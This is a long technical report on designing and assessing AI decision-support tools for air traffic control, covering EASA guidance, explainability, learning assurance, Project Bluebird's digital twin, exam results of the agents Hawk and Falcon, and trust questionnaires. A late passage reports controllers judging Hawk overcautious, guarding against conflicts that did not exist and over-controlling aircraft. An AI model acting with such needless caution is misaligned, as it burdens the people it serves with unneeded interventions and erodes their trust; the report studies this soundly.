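The Intelligent Sequence Assistant, a prototype for airport towers developed in the EU-funded HAIKU project, uses a neural network to order the aircraft arriving at and departing from a single runway. It shows each aircraft's place in the order as a number on the controller's electronic flight strips. In Kirwan's example, an arriving aircraft is flying faster than expected, which leaves too little time for a departure ahead of it. The assistant puts the arrival first, and the controller can ask to see why. If the controller does nothing for a short time, the assistant implements the change.

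Kirwan classes this as Level 2A. This is debatable because, under EASA's definition of 2A, the user can cross-check every decision, and a controller who is watching an aircraft abandon its landing may not even see the new sequence. On the engineer Thomas Sheridan's older ten-step scale of automation, acting once a human approves and acting unless a human vetoes in time are separate steps. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt, which here would mean 2B. Under either classification, the developer would need to find out how many changes take effect because the controller agreed and how many because she was looking elsewhere.

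### How long the controller has to judge an advisory

A controller can judge an advisory only in the time left after all the other necessary steps, and that time can be very short. In the earlier example, aircraft A is to climb through B's level. The adviser shows the advisory two and a half minutes before the two aircraft come within 5 nautical miles of each other, and it predicts that the climb will take two minutes. That leaves 30 seconds. Suppose the controller takes 10 seconds to notice the advisory and another 10 to give the clearance and hear the pilot repeat it, and the pilot takes 10 to start the climb. The controller then has no time to consider whether the advice is good, even if the predicted climb rate is exact.

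Designers can give the controller more time by having the tool advise a slightly larger manoeuvre than the minimum. In the earlier head-on example, the 6-degree turn must start immediately, with six minutes left, whereas a 12-degree turn still works with three minutes left. The aircraft flies slightly further, but the controller gets nearly three minutes to look at the advisory, finish something else and come back to it.

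EASA similarly requires that users of Level 2A systems be able to intervene in time, given how much they have to read and how critical the action is. Most of the teamwork objectives in Issue 02 apply only from Level 2, but this one takes little effort to apply to a Level 1B tool. A developer who can't meet it for some class of conflict should have the tool highlight those conflicts without proposing a solution.

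### How the controller overrides the tool and recovers

A controller can easily reject an advisory when the tool only advises, but what the tool should do next needs more thought. The two aircraft are still in conflict, so the example adviser should keep highlighting them until a clearance resolves the problem, without repeating the heading she has just rejected. It also needs a record of what she did instead. If she gives the pilot a different heading by radio and doesn't enter it, the adviser will keep predicting the old path, and its next advisory may undo her solution.

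Recovering from an accepted error is harder. Suppose she accepts the climb and A manages only 1,000 feet a minute. A must stop by level 340 to stay 1,000 feet below B, and it reaches that level after one minute. If an instruction to stop takes 20 seconds to have effect, she has 40 seconds to see that something is wrong. By then A has climbed about 670 feet instead of 1,000, which a busy controller could easily miss. After the first minute she needs some other manoeuvre, with a minute and a half left. So although the controller can always intervene in this design, that offers little protection. The adviser would have to compare the actual climb with the predicted one and warn her within seconds.

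### What EASA wants explained

EASA distinguishes explanations for engineers and investigators, who want to know how a model works, from operational explainability, which gives users understandable information about how the tool reached its result. EASA expects no special effort on operational explainability at Level 1A, where the user's work hardly changes. From Level 1B upwards, the applicant must decide how much explanation each of the tool's outputs needs. The objectives then cover five properties of an explanation.

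It must be clear and unambiguous. It must also be relevant, by which EASA means that the user can judge from it whether the advice is appropriate. Issue 02 lists what an explanation might contain:

- the goal of the advice and any trade-off behind it, such as accepting a longer route to keep a wider margin
- the elements of the situation that the tool took into account, and where the data came from
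- the steps or weights that led to the result
- the assumptions and context of the model's training

The third property is the level of detail, since no controller could read all of this about every heading. EASA would vary it with the user's expertise and general trust in the system, and with the time available. Designers could fix the level in advance, let users set it or have the tool adapt it to the situation.

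It would be better to tie an explanation's level of detail to the tool's reliability than to the user's trust. EASA reasons that a user who trusts the system may accept fewer details, while one who doesn't may want more. That describes what people ask for, but it seems mistaken as a design rule because it gives the least information to controllers who trust the tool too much, and they are the most likely to accept a wrong advisory. The example adviser makes most of its errors in climbs and descents, so advisories for those should come with fuller explanations, however much the controller trusts the tool.

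Timing is the fourth property. Training can provide some of the explanation in advance, which EASA calls latent explainability. A controller who has learned that the adviser assumes a typical mass for each aircraft type can supply that part herself. In operation, short-term tactical information should generally come before the action, and the user should be able to ask for more. EASA sees no benefit in real-time explanations in time-critical situations. If so, controllers must accept or ignore advice in those situations more or less on faith, which is another reason to withhold the advice unless the software has proved extremely reliable.

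Issue 02 covers the last property, validity, in one sentence and gives no method for showing it, although the other properties are worth little without it. A program can give a sensible reason for a heading even if that reason has nothing to do with how the model chose it. One partial test is to change the factor that the explanation cites. If the adviser cites crossing traffic as the reason for a turn, but the advisory stays the same when that traffic is removed from the simulation, the explanation is false.

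### Three displays for the example adviser

The developer of the example adviser could meet these objectives in very different ways, illustrated below by three displays of the same climb. The times are guesses at how long a controller needs to reach a proper judgement, and a real developer would have to measure them.

| Display | What the controller sees | Time to judge one advisory | Time for three at once |
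|---|---|---|---|
| Bare recommendation | "A: climb to 360" | 35 seconds | 105 seconds |
| Recommendation with reasons | The same, with B's position, the predicted margin and the climb rate needed | 20 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Several options | Three solutions, with evidence for and against each | 45 seconds | 135 seconds |

The bare recommendation is the quickest to read but slow to check, because the controller has to find the conflicting aircraft, estimate the climb and look for other traffic as though she had no tool. If three advisories arrive within two minutes, checking them takes nearly all of that time. She can instead accept each one unchecked in a couple of seconds, which becomes more tempting as she gets busier. This display suits advice that is almost never wrong or that does little harm when it is.

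Reasons save the controller time only if they contain something she can check. "Avoids B with least delay" just makes the advice sound better. A more useful display would show that aircraft A must climb at 1,200 feet a minute or more to pass safely above B, and that the advice assumes 1,500. She can then ask the pilot whether A can manage 1,200. In this case it can't because it is heavily loaded, so she catches the error. This threshold, below which the advice is wrong, is probably more useful to her than a full account of the model's reasoning. But it doesn't help her find other errors. If a third aircraft is missing from the adviser's data, every reason on the screen may be accurate and the climb still unsafe, so she also has to keep looking at the traffic.

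Several options give her more to choose from. The display might offer three:

1. Climb to 360 now. This needs one clearance and meets the agreed level, but fails if A climbs at less than 1,200 feet a minute.
2. Climb to 340, then continue after B has passed. This stays safe even if the radio fails, but needs a second clearance and may bring A to 360 late.
3. Turn A to pass behind B, then climb. This doesn't depend on the climb rate, but adds distance and may take A towards the next sector.

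A controller trained in the fail-safe method would probably choose the second plan, which the other two displays don't show. But if she were given three sets of options in two minutes, she wouldn't have time to compare them all. She may then just take the first plan on each list, in which case she is using the display as a bare recommendation and the other plans only add clutter.

The options display suits slower decisions. COMBI, a cockpit prototype from the HAIKU project, finds up to three alternative airports when bad weather closes the planned ones, and the pilots can question its selection. Kirwan reports that crews can take 12 to 15 minutes to find a suitable airport by themselves, while COMBI's calculation takes less than one. The pilots can therefore compare the airports for several minutes and still finish early, but few en route conflicts leave that much time.

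A sensible default for the example adviser would be to show the recommendation with reasons, and to make the other options available on request when the conflict is still several minutes away. It should always display the critical figure, because a controller asks for more information when she already has doubts, and most harmful errors raise no doubts. Simulator trials are needed to establish whether any of this makes controllers reject more of the wrong advisories.

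### A wider set of requirements

EASA's objectives mostly concern the tool and its user. Kirwan, writing from EUROCONTROL, offers a broader set of 165 detailed requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness. The requirements grew out of a review of seven decades of human factors research and are meant to help designers, whereas EASA's guidance is meant to set safeguards. They therefore also cover the service provider's practices and the competence and well-being of its staff, which Kirwan argues can affect how well people detect an AI's errors. Even with a perfect display, the example adviser could fail to meet the requirements on staff competence if the service provider cut controllers' training hours.

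Teams applied the set to three HAIKU prototypes: the tower assistant, COMBI and FOCUS, which directs a startled pilot's eyes to the instruments that matter. Kirwan concludes that the set scales, so teams can use it at different stages of a design and for AI with more or less autonomy. This matters because the list is long. A team with only a sketch can't answer detailed questions about alarms, and a tool that only proposes headings doesn't need rules for negotiating with its user.

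The evidence for this is preliminary. HAIKU produced both the requirements and the three prototypes, which were all at a fairly early stage, and the test was whether the requirements gave the project teams new insights that they found convincing. That is a reasonable first test of a design aid, but it doesn't establish that controllers using the resulting tools make fewer errors. For that reason, and because only one of the prototypes was for air traffic, a developer should treat the requirements as a source of questions rather than a standard to pass.

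### What a design review can catch

Many faults in the human role can be found on paper, long before a trial. The most productive method is to take one scenario and write down, second by second, what the tool shows, what the controller has to notice and do, and what else is happening in the sector. EASA asks for scenarios in which the tool performs badly as well as normal ones, and the poor-performance scenarios reveal the most faults. The following faults are common enough to check for specifically.

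| Fault | How it shows in the review |
|---|---|
| The role can't be performed in the time available | The timeline has entries for reading and speaking but none for judging, or it assumes that the controller is doing nothing else |
| The controller gets whatever tasks the software can't do | The document lists the tool's functions in detail and gives the controller a single line, such as "monitors and intervenes" |
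| The controller can't detect the errors she is responsible for | The team can't name one wrong advisory that the display would help her to recognise |
| Silence has two meanings | The screen looks the same when there is no conflict and when the tool has stopped assessing |
| Override leads nowhere | The scenario ends when the controller presses "reject", with the aircraft still in conflict |
| Nobody owns the advisory | The controller and the planner, asked separately, each say that the other deals with it |

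The second fault is a case of what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the result in her 1980s article "Ironies of Automation". The operator spends long periods watching a machine and then has to step in during the rare, hardest cases, which takes more training than the old job did. A reviewer who finds "monitors and intervenes" in a concept of operations should ask how often the controller will have to intervene, what will prompt her to, and when she last practised it.

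EASA expects applicants to involve user representatives from planning through to approval and to document that involvement. After a year on the project, however, those controllers know the example adviser's behaviour better than their colleagues will, and may need only five seconds to read a display that takes a newcomer twenty. The developer needs their knowledge of the job, but should also bring controllers who have never seen the tool to the review to check whether the role can be performed.

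## Testing whether the tool deserves trust

A tool with a clear task and a sensible display can still give bad advice, so the developer must next test the software itself. Learning assurance, EASA's proposed process for trained models, covers a model's development from its requirements and data to the finished product. Developers can do much of this work using thousands of recorded conflicts, without a controller present. An examination by air traffic control instructors covers far less traffic, but instructors can recognise poor controlling that nobody thought to measure. Project Bluebird, a partnership of NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, has worked on both approaches. It develops AI agents, programs that control simulated traffic by themselves.

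### Learning assurance, step by step

Engineers usually develop aviation software in a V-shaped process. They work down one side from requirements to code, then up the other, testing first the parts and then the whole. For trained models, EASA adds a second V that covers the learning, which makes a W. In simplified form, the steps are:

1. The team sets requirements for the model and declares its operational domain. "No more than 2% of climb and descent advisories wrong" is a requirement that someone can test, while "accurate advice" isn't.
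2. The team collects the data, looks for errors and gaps, and divides the data into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
3. It trains the model, uses the validation set to compare versions, and records the choices it made along the way.
4. It tests the trained model on the test set, which nobody has used until then.
5. It converts the model into the version that will run in the control room and tests that version again. It then connects the model to the radar and flight data and checks the whole tool against the original requirements.

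The repeat test in step 5 matters because engineers often compress a model or round its numbers to make it run faster, and a heading that was safe by a small margin may not be safe afterwards.

In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) apply some of these steps to Bluebird's digital twin, a computer model of the en route airspace that controllers manage from Swanwick. The twin draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. It can replay recorded traffic, or simulate how aircraft respond when a controller or an AI agent takes over chosen sectors.

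Even routine records contain errors that need correcting. An instruction to descend when ready sometimes appears in the data as an instruction to descend now, which would make a simulated aircraft descend too early. Nobody can listen to millions of radio messages to find these errors, so the team uses radar tracks to see how long each pilot waited and relabels the instruction accordingly. Two aircraft recorded by mistake under one callsign look like a single aircraft moving impossibly fast, so a filter for implausible speeds might discard two good tracks.

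The twin also contains a trained model, which predicts climbs, descents and speeds. It starts from BADA, EUROCONTROL's standard model of aircraft performance. Leaving out a correction for air temperature, BADA calculates

climb rate = (thrust − drag) × airspeed ÷ weight × energy share,

where the energy share is the part of the spare power that goes into gaining height instead of speed. The equation explains why missing mass data matters so much to the example adviser (invented, like all its numbers). If an aircraft weighs a quarter more than the tool assumes, it climbs at most four-fifths as fast. An expected 1,500 feet a minute becomes 1,200, the lowest rate at which aircraft A passes safely above B in the earlier example. Bluebird's model keeps BADA's equation but learns corrections to thrust, drag and airspeed from recorded flights. It can produce the most likely path or a whole range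 of plausible ones.

*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) compares the most likely path with BADA's on a week of descents by Boeing 737-800s. The average error in the rate of descent fell by 44%, from 1,009 to 566 feet a minute, and the error in airspeed fell by 27%. This is a substantial improvement, but the remaining error in the rate of descent is still larger than the 500 feet a minute by which the example adviser misjudged aircraft A. The test week, in July 2019, also falls within the period that Keane and colleagues give for the training data, July to September 2019. Unless the team excluded that week's flights from the training data, the comparison overstates the new model's advantage.

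### Generalisation and robustness

A model generalises if it performs about as well on new data as on the data used to train it. EASA's *Concept Paper* lists the trade-off between bias and variance among the problems developers must deal with to achieve this. A model with high bias is too simple to capture the pattern in the data, while one with high variance fits random noise in its training data. For example, a tool that had in effect memorised last summer's conflicts would score very well on them but badly on this winter's.

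Whether a test can detect this depends on how the team divides its data. Radar produces a new picture every six seconds, so a conflict that lasts several minutes appears in many pictures. If the team divides the pictures at random, pictures of the same conflict go into both the training and test sets, and the model is tested largely on conflicts it was trained on. Holding out whole days or sectors for testing is safer, as Keane and colleagues suggest for agents that control real-world traffic.

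Robustness is the ability to keep performing under all foreseeable conditions, including adverse ones such as missing data. It includes stability, which means a small change in the input should produce only a small change in the output. If moving an aircraft 50 metres on the radar changes the advice from a left turn to a right turn, the model is unstable at that point. Some of these jumps are unavoidable, because a head-on conflict can have a solution on either side and none in the middle. Designers then have to make sure the displayed advisory doesn't flicker between the two.

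### A data check on the example adviser

Keane and colleagues describe a method for finding gaps in data, taken from EASA's guidance. The developer chooses the features that matter, divides each into ranges, and counts the examples in every combination. Suppose the developer of the example adviser has 4,000 recorded cases in which a controller let one aircraft climb through another's level. The developer divides aircraft types into four groups, altitude into three bands and wind strength into two, which makes 24 combinations. Each contains at least 100 cases, so the data look complete.

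The developer then adds the observed climb rate as a stand-in for mass. Only 60 of the 4,000 aircraft (1.5%) climbed at less than 1,200 feet a minute. Among all climbs recorded in the sector, the share is 8%. The 60 aircraft average only 2.5 in each of the 24 combinations. Slow climbers are underrepresented because controllers noticed them and held them below the crossing traffic. A model trained on these cases would learn that climbing through another aircraft's level nearly always works, because controllers had already prevented most of the climbs that wouldn't have worked. Another year of the same records would have the same gap. The developer has to add the cases in which the controller stopped the climb, or simulate slow climbs.

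This check only works if somebody thinks of the right feature, and no data set is large enough to include every feature. Ten features with five ranges each make almost 10 million combinations, so even Bluebird's 20 million flights would average only about two per combination. Keane and colleagues mention clustering similar records or reducing the number of features as alternatives, but either could hide a small group, such as heavily loaded climbers, inside a larger one.

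### A robustness check

For this check, the developer takes 200 conflicts from the test set in which the adviser recommends a climb or descent. When the simulated aircraft climb and descend at the rates the real ones achieved, the adviser is right in 158 of them, which is the 79% given earlier. The developer then simulates those 158 again with every aircraft climbing or descending a third more slowly than the adviser predicted, and 30 end in a loss of separation. Only 128 of the 200 advisories, or 64%, were therefore right with a margin, while the other 30 correct ones were right because the aircraft happened to perform normally.

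EASA's guidance gives the developer no figure to compare with this 64%. EASA intended to complete its suggested means of compliance with industry standards that were still in preparation and the results of MLEAP, the research project on data and robustness. Better measurement will help, but someone still has to decide how much coverage or robustness is enough for each use.

Bluebird's team met the same difficulty when they checked whether the twin's simulated descents vary as much as real ones. They compared simulated and real times for 737-800s to reach the bottom of their descent. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the cumulative curves for simulated and real flights, was 0.158 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the simulated times would have to shift to match the real ones, was 31.8 seconds. Keane and colleagues set no threshold for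 failure. They considered whether the distributions looked similar and whether the model improved on its earlier versions. That approach is reasonable in research, but an applicant for approval would need to connect such numbers to a hazard, for example by calculating how close a 30-second error could bring two aircraft.

### Machine Basic Training

A model can meet all its requirements and still do something any controller would reject, because nobody thought to write a requirement against it. To avoid this problem, Bluebird used the requirements that people have to meet. Its agents take a version of the simulator exams from NATS's basic course, which trainees normally pass after five months of full-time instruction.

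The team can trace the exam's content to law. UK Regulation 2015/340 sets the legal requirements for training controllers. A Civil Aviation Authority document, CAP 794, groups these requirements by type of control and adds detail. The Medway exercises represent en route work, known as area control, and NATS keeps an internal index that maps the requirements for it to its own lessons and tests. Some objectives, such as knowledge of aviation law, belong in written or oral exams, so Carvell and colleagues kept only the 39 that NATS measures through practical assessment. In 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, they then worked out which detailed behaviours a test for machines should cover.

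The result, Machine Basic Training, grades agents on four of the course's six competencies.

| Competency | What the agent has to do | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keep aircraft separated and ensure that they stay separated, in catch-up, crossing and head-on conflicts | Telling pilots about nearby traffic |
| Controlling | Give suitable headings and levels, allowing for aircraft performance and the sector's boundaries | Identifying arriving aircraft; handling aircraft without transponders |
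| Planning | Find conflicts early, choose safe solutions and put tasks in order | Keeping the flight strips up to date, which the twin does automatically |
| Coordination | Deliver aircraft at the agreed point and level | Negotiating by voice with neighbouring sectors |
| Communication | Not graded | Standard phrases; checking that pilots repeat instructions correctly |
| Human factors | Not graded | Attitude to training; resilience after mistakes |

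Some of these omissions matter little for a decision-support tool, because the controller still talks to the pilots. Others make the task easier than it would be in service. The twin lets an agent send several instructions at once, whereas a controller has one radio frequency and must send the urgent ones first. The team can also switch off the simulated wind for an agent that can't handle it.

Developers may run their agents on the course's training exercises as often as they like, but the exam exercises are hidden from the agents, as they are from trainees. In the exam, an agent controls three 30-minute exercises. An instructor observes each run and writes a report that grades every competency on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then uses all the reports to judge each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark,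 but a candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. A small, isolated error is unlikely to fail a candidate, but a repeated flaw in technique may.

### How Hawk and Falcon did

Pepper and colleagues count five mature agents, at least one of which uses reinforcement learning, but report exam results for only two, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk is rules-based and follows a decision tree of rules that its developers took from training materials and expert interviews. Falcon is optimisation-based and has no rules of technique. It searches for the combination of waypoints and levels that gets every aircraft to its exit as efficiently as possible without breaking the safety constraints. So neither is a trained model of the kind that learning assurance is for.

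| Agent and date | Judged satisfactory | Judged unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

The written reports were probably more useful to the developers than the grades. In January, Hawk's assessor noted three cases in which aircraft failed to reach their exit levels, one by so much that it affected two other sectors. The assessor also found that Hawk's plans were short-term and didn't always account for the bigger picture. The developers changed the rules to give more priority to exit levels, find conflicts sooner and position aircraft early. In August, every aircraft left at its agreed level. Falcon had passed coordination in January because its developers had made the exit conditions a constraint in the problem. It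 did worse than Hawk at controlling, since the most efficient path is often not one an instructor would teach.

Some of Hawk's improvement may be specific to the exam. Carvell and colleagues checked the simulator on three exam exercises that they say were used to assess the agents, so Hawk probably took the same three in both rounds. Hawk had no access to the exercises between rounds, but its developers had read detailed reports on how it had failed. Learning assurance keeps test data separate to avoid this problem. According to Keane and colleagues, the college has 12 versions of the assessment, so a future round could use new ones.

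### Why keeping aircraft apart was not enough

Neither agent lost separation in its exam, but Hawk failed Safety because the assessor found one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. Falcon's assessor also reported several situations in which safety was not ensured. The fail-safe method is meant to ensure separation, and it has to work even if the wind changes, the pilot responds slowly or the aircraft climbs badly.

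An examiner can't tell from the distances on the radar screen whether a controller has ensured separation, and the Medway exercises make this even harder. For these exercises, the twin reproduces the college's simulator, and Keane and colleagues note that the college simulations contain none of the uncertainty about aircraft performance found in real traffic, so a climb that should take two minutes does. An agent can therefore rely on exact predictions and never lose separation. An examiner will find this fault only by considering what would have happened if the aircraft had been slow.

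Such a simulator would not reveal the example adviser's 30 lucky climbs and descents. They also show a weakness in the definition of a right advisory used so far, which requires only that aircraft would stay separated and leave the sector as agreed. If a right advisory must also ensure separation, the adviser's score drops from 79% to 64% for climbs and descents, and from 95% to 92% overall, even if every right advisory for level flight meets the stricter definition.

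This standard should apply to machines too, even though software can recalculate every path at each radar update and so correct a slow climb sooner than a busy controller would. A correction is useless if the pilot's radio has failed. With a decision-support tool, the speed helps even less, because the controller has to notice the new advisory, judge it and pass it on.

The twin includes an automatic measure of the same quality, which Keane and colleagues call technical safety. It adds a large margin of uncertainty to each predicted path and checks that the aircraft stay apart without further instructions. Unlike an instructor, it can cover thousands of hours of simulated traffic. It needs to be checked against instructors' judgements, because it would pass Hawk's mistakes if the margin were too narrow and fail good controllers if it were too wide.

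### Whether instructors agree on the grades

An exam that depends on judgement is useful only if different instructors reach similar judgements. To test whether they do, Carvell and colleagues replayed 19 runs of about half an hour each in the twin, some by trainees and some by agents. At least seven instructors graded each run independently.

Spearman's rho measures how similarly two people rank the same performances. It is 1 if the order is identical, 0 if there is no relation and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The mean among the instructors was 0.59. Kendall's W measures agreement across a whole group, from 0 to 1, and was 0.64. These figures contain almost the same information. For m raters who rank every performance without ties,

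mean rho = (m × W − 1) ÷ (m − 1),

so with seven raters, a W of 0.64 implies a mean rho of 0.58. They shouldn't count as two separate confirmations.

The team then used a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the agreement. They repeatedly shuffled the instructors' scores at random and recalculated both figures. The real values were clearly higher than the shuffled ones, so the instructors were responding to something in the performances. The instructors also graded agents about as consistently as they graded trainees, which is reassuring because a machine's unfamiliar behaviour might have forced them to guess.

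But agreement that beats chance may still be too weak for deciding who passes. Two instructors whose rankings correlate at 0.59 will often differ over a particular run. If we take 0.59 as the reliability of one instructor's grades, the usual formula for combining raters gives a much higher reliability, about 0.91, for the average of seven. In the exam, one instructor grades each run, and the three runs and an assessor are meant to even out the differences. The study tested only the instructors' grades, so a second assessor might still reach a different verdict from the same reports.

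Agreement among the instructors does not show that their grades are correct, either. They all teach at the same college, so they might all mark down a safe but unfamiliar solution. Researchers would need a different study to learn whether higher grades go with safer control of real traffic.

### How closely the twin matches the college simulator

The grades also depend on the twin reproducing the exercises accurately. If an exercise sends two aircraft towards the same point and one arrives late, the conflict may disappear and the agent gets credit without having resolved it. The team therefore gave the twin the clearances that trainees had issued on the college simulator and compared the aircraft's paths in the two systems. Instructors suggested that errors of up to 2.5 nautical miles sideways or 5 flight levels (500 feet) vertically were unlikely to alter the conflicts.

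In the three exam exercises, the mean errors were far smaller, from 0.17 to 0.26 nautical miles horizontally and from 10 to 37 feet vertically. All aircraft stayed within the limits in one exercise, 97.9% did in another and 92.1% in the third. The team checked each aircraft outside the limits to confirm that it neither created nor removed a conflict. Pepper and colleagues also found that the mean errors in the 31 training exercises were well below the limits.

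Each limit is half the separation minimum, so if two aircraft are each 2.5 nautical miles out in opposite directions, the distance between them is off by 5 nautical miles, enough to create or remove a conflict. The individual checks are therefore more convincing than the percentages. The comparison also left out aircraft that received clearances the twin and agents don't yet use. A close match with the college simulator is not evidence about real aircraft, so the errors in the 737 descents are a better guide there.

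### Failures peculiar to machines

The exam has already exposed a weakness in one AI agent. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by the air traffic industry's trade body, CANSO, Richard Cannon of NATS describes an agent that couldn't plan fast enough to take an exam in real time. Its developers limited how far ahead it planned, and it then failed, partly because of poor long-term planning. Cannon attributes the failure to processing power and considers the underlying design solid. He may well be right about the cause, but controllers need the advice in time, and an untimed test would have missed the problem.

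The syllabus is less likely to catch other faults because it was written for people. Examiners can reasonably assume that a trainee who separates two crossing aircraft today will manage it tomorrow when one of them has a missing flight plan, so the course doesn't need to include dozens of variations on a problem the trainee has just solved. Examiners can't assume the same of software. A fault in a tool can also appear in every sector that uses it, possibly on the same day, whereas a trainee's weakness affects only the sector where that person works.

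Ninety minutes without a loss of separation is very little evidence. If losses occur at random at a constant rate, seeing none in 1.5 hours only rules out, with 95% confidence, rates above 3 ÷ 1.5, or two an hour. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000 hours with the same confidence, an agent would have to control traffic for 30,000 hours without a loss. Trainees face the same short exam, but those who pass go on to advanced training before they handle real traffic. An agent can complete some of the missing hours in the twin, which, according to Pepper and colleagues, simulates a single sector at about 50 times real speed. At that speed, 30,000 hours would take 25 days. Those hours are only useful if the simulated traffic includes the slow climbs, storms and radio failures that cause trouble in real sectors.

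### Later work with the agents

Controllers have since found faults in the agents that would not show up in a count of lost separations. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had controllers comment aloud while watching Hawk and Falcon run a simulated sector. The display marked which other aircraft each agent treated as relevant to its decision. In one case Hawk was guarding against a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one, but the difference in speed was only 12 knots, so the faster aircraft would gain just one nautical mile every five minutes. The controllers saw no problem to solve. They also said Hawk was over-controlling when it kept an aircraft on an assigned heading after the aircraft could have resumed its own navigation.

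These findings are preliminary and come from sessions meant to improve the agents, but they also matter for the design of advisory tools. A tool as cautious as Hawk would propose solutions to conflicts that don't exist, and controllers might come to ignore it as they do an alarm that is often false. Procter and colleagues conclude that an agent can be safe and easy to understand and still not win controllers' trust if it doesn't control traffic to their professional standards.

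The project's next test will use live traffic. In *Aerospace America*, Karp and Iannotta describe a trial planned for 2026 in which an agent receives live data and controls copies of the aircraft in the twin while controllers at Swanwick handle the real ones. In an earlier trial with recorded traffic, an agent ran the London Middle sector while controllers worked the sector above it, and the Turing Institute called the results promising. The project had its live data feed by January 2026 but does not appear to have published results from the live trial yet. Any results will need careful reading, because once the agent turns an aircraft that the real controller left alone, the copy and the original follow different paths, and the agent's apparent success then depends partly on how well the twin predicts what the aircraft would have done.

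All these tests put the agent in charge of the traffic. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) also considers a use closer to the example adviser, in which the controller runs the sector and the agent recommends actions. This could be harder for the software. Hawk does well partly because it positions aircraft early for later climbs, but a controller who rejects some of its advice creates situations that Hawk would never have produced itself.

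A developer could test for this using the college's records of trainees' exercises. The twin would replay a trainee's run and stop at a random moment, and the adviser would issue an advisory. Instructors would then grade the advice without knowing whether it came from a person or a machine. The sample should include runs that were going badly, because a controller who has fallen behind is most likely to need the advice and least able to check it.

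## Measuring how much operators trust and rely on the tool

Researchers have to watch controllers use the example adviser (invented, like all its numbers) to find out how often they accept its wrong advice. They can also ask controllers what they think of it, or record their eye movements and heart rates. These methods measure different things, and researchers who rely on the wrong one in a trial can favour the more dangerous of two designs.

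### EUROCONTROL's trust questionnaire

EUROCONTROL commissioned a questionnaire specifically for controllers, the SHAPE Automation Trust Index (SATI). SHAPE was a project, begun in 2000, on how new automation affects controllers. Kelly and colleagues describe SATI in the measurement volume of their 2003 guidelines. They started from a general scale of trust in computers that Madsen and Gregor published in 2000. They preferred it to the better-known scale by Jian, Bisantz and Drury, whose wording they considered emotional and likely to bias people against the system.

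In the last version they tested, the controller marks her overall trust in the system on a line from 0% to 100% before the day's simulator runs. After the runs she marks it again and rates the tool from −5 to +5 on seven qualities:

- reliability, meaning how much of the time it works
- accuracy of the data it displays
- how well she understands its behaviour
- faith, or how far she would believe it in unknown situations
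- how much she likes using it
- familiarity, meaning how easy and natural it is to use
- robustness, or how well it recovers from errors

She then ranks the seven by importance and gives separate percentages for her trust in the tool, the simulated system, her colleagues, others such as pilots, and herself. This profile is more useful to a designer than a single total. For example, a tool that scores well on accuracy but badly on understanding probably needs a better display.

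Four controllers tried an early version in November 2000, and 20 more tried a revised one that December. All of them completed it, but the larger group objected to the central question. They said that their confidence in a tool could vary but that a controller either trusts a tool or doesn't, so a trust level of 57% meant nothing to them. On a follow-up form, 78% agreed that their trust was all or nothing, and 78% agreed that they had degrees of confidence. Kelly and colleagues therefore drafted a version with a yes-or-no question about trust and a percentage for confidence. They also added usefulness and dropped faith, after two former controllers said there was no place in air traffic control for faith in the unknown. They hadn't tested this version when they published it.

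The larger problem is that nobody had compared SATI scores with what controllers did. Kelly and colleagues wanted to do this, but their first simulation had too few controllers and the second had technical faults. The faults also affected the scores, because after a week of simulator trouble controllers had little trust in anything connected with the simulator, including the tools. According to EUROCONTROL's *SHAPE* page, a 2007 revision made the project's questionnaires easier to use and improved their psychometric properties (their quality as measuring instruments). A developer should still ask for evidence that the scores predict behaviour.

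Controllers' stated standards can also differ from their behaviour. In the follow-up, 56% said they would use a tool only if it met a minimum level of reliability, which they put between 99.95% and 100%. The example adviser, at 95%, would fall far short of this, yet controllers in the earlier example accepted most of its advice. The psychologist Neville Moray, who reviewed the work, suggested also asking controllers how many failures they had experienced in the past month, to see whether their standards came from experience or wishful thinking.

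### Whether trust and distrust are separate

Researchers use the trust scale by Jian, Bisantz and Drury more than any other, according to the survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023). People rate 12 statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system". NASA researchers adapted the scale for controllers in 2013, and *Adapting a Human–Automation Trust Scale to an Air Traffic Management Environment* reports that the items gave consistent results in two experiments.

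Jian and colleagues found correlations of −0.95 and −0.96 between trust and distrust, so they treated the two as opposite ends of one dimension. Researchers who follow them reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12 items. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested this by showing 1,485 people two videos, one of a chatbot and one of an automated vehicle. Each person saw one system work well and the other fail. The correlation was only −0.70, so each score accounted for about half of the variation in the other.

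A model with separate trust and distrust factors also fitted the answers better than a single-factor model, though neither fitted well. RMSEA, a measure of misfit that should be below 0.06, was 0.103 for the two-factor model and 0.157 for the single-factor model. The items within each group were consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people answer all the items similarly, was 0.94 for trust and 0.88 for distrust.

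*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) found the same two groups of items across two studies of 270 people each, but still recommends the overall score, partly because alpha for all 12 items was 0.94. This is a weak argument because two strongly related groups of items can also produce a high alpha. Both papers acknowledge that the split may come from the wording, since people sometimes misread negative statements or answer them differently. Scharowski and colleagues advise reporting the two scores separately, which seems safer because anyone who wants a total can still calculate it.

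Controllers with importantly different attitudes to the tool can get the same total. Suppose one controller gives every trust item and every distrust item a 6, because she has learned that the adviser is excellent in level flight and poor in climbs. Another has hardly used it and averages 3 on trust and 1.8 on distrust. Once the distrust items are reversed, both score 4.33. The first controller's distrust is also desirable, since one of the distrust items is "I am wary of the system" and a controller ought to be wary of the adviser's climbs and descents.

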